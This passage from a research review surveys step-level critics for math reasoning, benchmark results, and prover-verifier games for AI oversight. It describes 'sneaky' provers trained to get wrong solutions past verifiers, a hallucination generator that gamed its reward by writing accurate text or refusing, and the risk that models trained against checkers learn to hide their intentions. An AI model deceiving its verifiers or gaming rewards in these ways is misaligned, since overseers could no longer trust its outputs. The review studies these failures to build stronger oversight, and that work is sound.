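SPC beat the baselines it was compared with, but stronger checkers already existed. In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues measured an official F1 of 87.9 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. Averaged over the four problem sources, o1-mini located the exact error in about 82% of faulty solutions and passed 95% of correct ones. Chen and colleagues did not compare SPC with o1-mini. The two were tested differently, but o1-mini's test was harder in most respects, so o1-mini would probably have beaten SPC.

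Small open models have since overtaken GPT-4o on this benchmark too. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), a trained evaluator with at most 20 billion parameters beats a 72-billion-parameter process reward model by an average of 7.3 points. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), Qwen3-14B reaches an F1 of 71.6 without training as a critic, and the smaller Qwen3-8B reaches 72.3 after an adjustment to its internal activations that controls how strict it is. Large-scale training on step labels still works well, though. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest model overall on ProcessBench is still Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model from early 2025 that had such training.

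Harder tests separate the models more clearly. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong.

Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy on single steps, the same measure used for SPC. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, and the open model gpt-oss-20B scored 75.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model SPC was trained from, scored 48.8%, which is no better than guessing. Weak checkers failed mainly by accepting almost every step. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores 78.3 at locating errors on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 at the same task in Pandit and colleagues' tests. SPC was not among the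 29 models tested, but these results give reason to doubt that its ProcessBench score would carry over to proofs by frontier models.

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on the same solutions, using balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two recalls. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. With Pandit and colleagues' original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as the 85.8 GPT-5 scored a year earlier. Progress on this benchmark may have slowed, or disputable labels may limit how high a model can score.

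Several cheaper checks can also be better than one expensive one. Wang and colleagues had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b judge each solution separately and then reach a consensus. The panel beat Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8 to 16% of the cost of Opus 4.6. For whole proofs, the verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all find it correct. Its F1 was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

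Researchers now use frontier models for the labelling that once needed people. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 finds the earliest wrong step in each solution. It has access to the reference solution, which SPC's critic never has.

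## Prover–verifier games and later adversarial training of verifiers

SPC adapts the older idea of a prover–verifier game, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that its solution is right and the verifier learns to accept only correct solutions. Anil and colleagues (2021) connected this game to AI alignment in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They studied yes-or-no questions in toy settings and proved that some versions of the rules lead to better outcomes than others. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played the game with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems.

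### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI wanted solutions that people can check easily, a property they call legibility. Training only for correct answers made their model's solutions less legible. The model became very good at the problems, but it started solving each one in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

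The game is designed to achieve two properties. Let $c(x,z)=1$ if solution $z$ to problem $x$ has the correct answer, and let $v(x,z)=1$ if the verifier accepts it.

- **Completeness:** the prover $\pi$ always writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it, so $c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ for every $x$.
- **Soundness:** no prover $\pi'$ of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted, so $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ implies $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$.

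A verifier can achieve completeness alone by accepting every solution, or soundness alone by rejecting every solution. Soundness is stricter than high recall on a fixed set of wrong solutions, because it covers any wrong solution an opponent could produce. Real networks only approximate either property, so the team measured how hard a verifier was to fool.

One large model plays both provers, with a prompt that sets its role as helpful or sneaky. In each round, a much smaller verifier first learns to score solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, using the answer key for labels. The large model then trains with reinforcement learning. It earns reward for convincing solutions that are correct when it plays the helpful prover and incorrect when it plays the sneaky one. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's training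 data changes.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers solely to fool them. These provers generally needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power could not be fooled after round 0, at least within the 8,000 steps tested. One with a thousandth could still be fooled until round 4.

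The game also helped people check solutions, although it had trained the prover only against a small model. In a study with 75 contractors and about 16,000 judgments, people checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover was solving many more problems. Sneaky solutions seemed to get harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

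Training provers to be legible made them less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 points: the legible model solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They split the prover into two models. The solver is trained to get correct answers and then frozen, and the translator is trained to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover–verifier game.

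That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the split. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning separately first, which Kim and Lee name as a possible cause of its low score. They also did not test the translations on people. And they count a translation as "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the original, even if it argues for that answer in a completely different way.

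### From whole solutions to single steps

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that their sneaky prover could produce flawed work for training critics. SPC does something similar, but most parts of its game differ from theirs.

| | Kirchner and colleagues | SPC |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaky model writes | A whole solution | One rewritten step |
| Checker gives | A score | A written critique and a verdict |
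| Work counts as wrong if | Its final answer is wrong | Repeated completions from it all fail |
| Helpful prover | Yes | None |
| Checker's size | Usually far smaller than the prover | Same as the generator |
| Attacks on the checker | Newly trained sneaky provers | SPC's own generators |

SPC's critic judges single steps, so it can point to where a solution goes wrong. However, labels for steps are less certain than labels for whole solutions. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake, but a step may still be correct even if every completion that follows it reaches a wrong answer.

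SPC has no helpful prover, so it doesn't train solvers to write clearly. Chen and colleagues consider the accuracy lost in the earlier game a drawback, and SPC avoids that loss by leaving the solver unchanged. But if later solvers write in ways that are harder to follow, the critic has to check their steps as written.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. SPC's generators trained only against the round 0 critic, so their win rates are weak evidence of how well the final critic would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Using the critic's verdicts to reward a solver would create such an opponent, even if nobody intended it.

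Equal size might make this problem worse. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. Equal size doesn't prevent gains in accuracy, since SPC's critic became more accurate against a generator of its own size, as did the checkers in two of the later projects below. But nobody has reported the attack that would show whether equal size limits robustness in SPC.

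### Later versions of the game

The closest successor to SPC is *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025). A generator again corrupts correct steps, but its opponent is a process reward model, and the two take turns training, five small updates at a time. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps. The rest are errors from current and past generators, so that it can still detect earlier kinds of error. The generator gets +1 for an error that the reward model misses, 0 for one that it catches and −1 for a harmless rewrite. SPC gives −1 for both caught errors and harmless rewrites.

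A program labels each rewritten step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. This takes much less compute than repeated completions, and it can label an error that leaves the final answer intact. In one example, a solver cancels a common factor that equals zero at the point in question and still gets the right value. The trained model flagged the step, while a reward model trained on automatically generated step labels missed it. However, the program may label a valid step wrong if it differs from the reference.

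Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by their model scored 3.4 points higher than solvers guided by the best rival reward model, averaged over five benchmarks and four solvers. However, the individual scores they list give an average gain of about 2.3 points. They also used the model to reward a solver during training, which Chen and colleagues did not try with SPC. That solver reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 80.0% for a solver rewarded only for its final answers.

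Juneja and colleagues' reward model repeatedly missed errors in which a theorem is applied where its conditions don't hold. For example, it accepted the use of the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate from one term to the next. They suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors, so the reward model was trained on few of them. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model, which fits that explanation.

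*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) returned to whole solutions and changed the checker's reward. The checker writes a diagnosis, which a third model uses to try to repair the solution. A successful repair raises the checker's reward, so its explanations affect the reward directly, unlike in SPC. With these diagnoses, five models repaired between 66% and 70% of the flawed solutions on average, compared with 36% to 53% using their own diagnoses.

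Those flawed solutions came from the game's own sneaky model, so the test doesn't show how well the checker diagnoses ordinary mistakes. The checker is also given the correct answer during training. This suits a tutoring program, one of the uses Zou and colleagues have in mind, but someone overseeing solutions to hard problems would have no answer to give it.

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the game outside mathematics. Their detector reads a document and a model's text about it, and looks for claims that the document contradicts or doesn't support. The generator writes such claims and gets a higher reward when the detector usually misses them, but no reward when the detector always misses them.

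The generator soon learned to exploit the reward by writing accurate text. The detector did not flag this text, so the generator was rewarded as if it had hidden an error. The team then rewarded only text that omitted the known correct answer or named something absent from both the question and the document. The generator next learned to refuse or to write empty replies, so the team added a penalty for those. Without the first safeguard, the average reward was a perfect 1.0, and none of the ten examples that the team read contained a false claim. With both safeguards, nine out of ten examples contained one.

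SPC's validity test does the same job as these safeguards, and mathematics makes that job easier. On RAGTruth, a set of model-written texts in which people marked the unsupported claims, the detector reached an F1 of 74.3 after three rounds. A version trained by reinforcement on human labels, without the game, reached 70.1. (F1 here combines the share of bad texts it catches with the share of its flags that are right.)

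### Whether the opponent has to adapt

Yang and colleagues ran the control experiment that SPC lacks. They trained one detector against a generator that kept learning and another against a frozen generator, with the same total amount of reinforcement learning. Both detectors started with an average score of 82.5 across eleven detection tasks.

After one round, the detector scored 83.8 with the adapting generator and 83.3 with the frozen one. After two, the scores were 84.4 and 73.6. The early gains needed hardly any adaptation, which is consistent with SPC, where most of the improvement on ProcessBench came in the first round. In the second round, the detector trained against the adapting generator gained only 0.6 points. The large gap arose because the detector trained against the frozen generator fell below its score from before the game. Adaptation seems to have helped more by preventing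 overtraining on stale examples than by teaching the detector new skills.

*RLAC* (2025) tests the reverse case by comparing a frozen critic with an adapting one. A generator writes code or short biographies, the critic picks one test or fact that it predicts will fail, and an outside check determines whether it does. In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the adapting critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator solved 92.1% of the benchmark problems after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the adapting one.

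For biographies, the frozen critic led to slightly higher factual precision than the adapting one (0.825 compared with 0.817), but only because the generator had learned to state fewer facts. It gave about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with 22 with the adapting critic.

This generator was trained to be right, not to hide errors, so *RLAC* provides little evidence on whether SPC's critic benefits from training against an opponent that also learns. But even a generator trained only to satisfy a fixed critic drifted towards errors that the critic missed, so SPC's critic would probably need further training if its verdicts were used to reward a solver.

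### Invented errors and natural ones

The main objection to all these games is that invented errors may look nothing like natural ones. A generator is trained to produce whatever beats its opponent, so a checker could learn to spot mistakes that no solver makes.

In one version of Kirchner and colleagues' game, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and the team suspects that the verifier learned to judge solutions by style instead of mathematics. SPC could have the same problem, because every wrong step in its game comes from the generator and every correct step comes from a solver.

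Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, tested the objection directly. They trained one model both to plant bugs in working programs and to fix them, using automatic tests to check whether a program worked. They then gave it bugs from four other sources. In an "anchored" version of the game, the model also trained on some of 900 reference bugs from those sources and earned extra reward for planting bugs that resembled them.

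| Bugs fixed (%) | Before the game | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people in correct code | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Models' failed programs, edited by people | 30.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Failed programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Failed programs by gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |

Choi and colleagues describe plain self-play as getting worse on human-written bugs. In one set of results, performance rose early and then slipped back, but still ended above the starting point. With a different starting model, the score on human-written bugs fell slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. In a separate comparison in the same paper, plain self-play scored only 31.7% on them, and the paper does not explain the difference. Each source supplied just 127 bugs, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

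The "human" bugs are also not natural errors, because people planted them. The last two rows are closer to what a critic of reasoning faces, since those programs contain genuine mistakes by models. Plain self-play helped little there (for the Qwen model, 11 bugs fixed instead of 9), while anchoring helped a lot. Training on the same reference bugs with a frozen generator did not produce this large gain either, scoring 10.2% and 12.6%. The real examples seem to have been most useful when they also steered the generator.

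The objection is weaker against SPC than against the plain self-play in this experiment. The game raised the critic's balanced accuracy on all three of SPC's test sets, in which people had labelled mistakes that models made while solving problems. A critic that had only learned the generator's style would not have improved, because solvers wrote both the correct and the wrong steps in these sets.

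One likely reason is that SPC's training already discourages drift. Its generator first learned from real wrong steps in PRM800K, and its training objective penalizes it for moving far from that starting point. It also played for only two rounds, which left little time to drift. Chen and colleagues did not test the game without these limits, so this explanation is a guess. After the game, the critic had lower recall on wrong steps in DeltaBench, which might be a sign of drift, although it also raised fewer false alarms there.

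### Limits for oversight

Chen and colleagues tested SPC only on mathematics, where a program can check final answers. The work on hallucinations shows that the game can be used in other subjects, but Yang and colleagues still relied on questions with known answers and had to repeatedly fix flaws in the reward. A research plan or a legal argument may have no final answer to check and no agreed way to tell whether a rewritten step has ruined it.

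All these methods use a trusted reference during training, whether an answer key, a worked solution or a set of tests. The problems people most need help with often have no such reference. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on a varied set of problems with known answers would carry over to problems without known answers, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

A step critic such as SPC's also needs written reasoning steps, so it has nothing to check when a model gives only an answer.

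A translator like Kim and Lee's could supply a written argument afterwards. That may be enough for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. But the argument would not show why a model chose a particular plan, or whether it had considered something it left out. A related risk, which Kirchner and colleagues point out, is that training the original reasoning to satisfy a checker could teach a model to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving that reasoning alone and training a separate model to write the version that people check.
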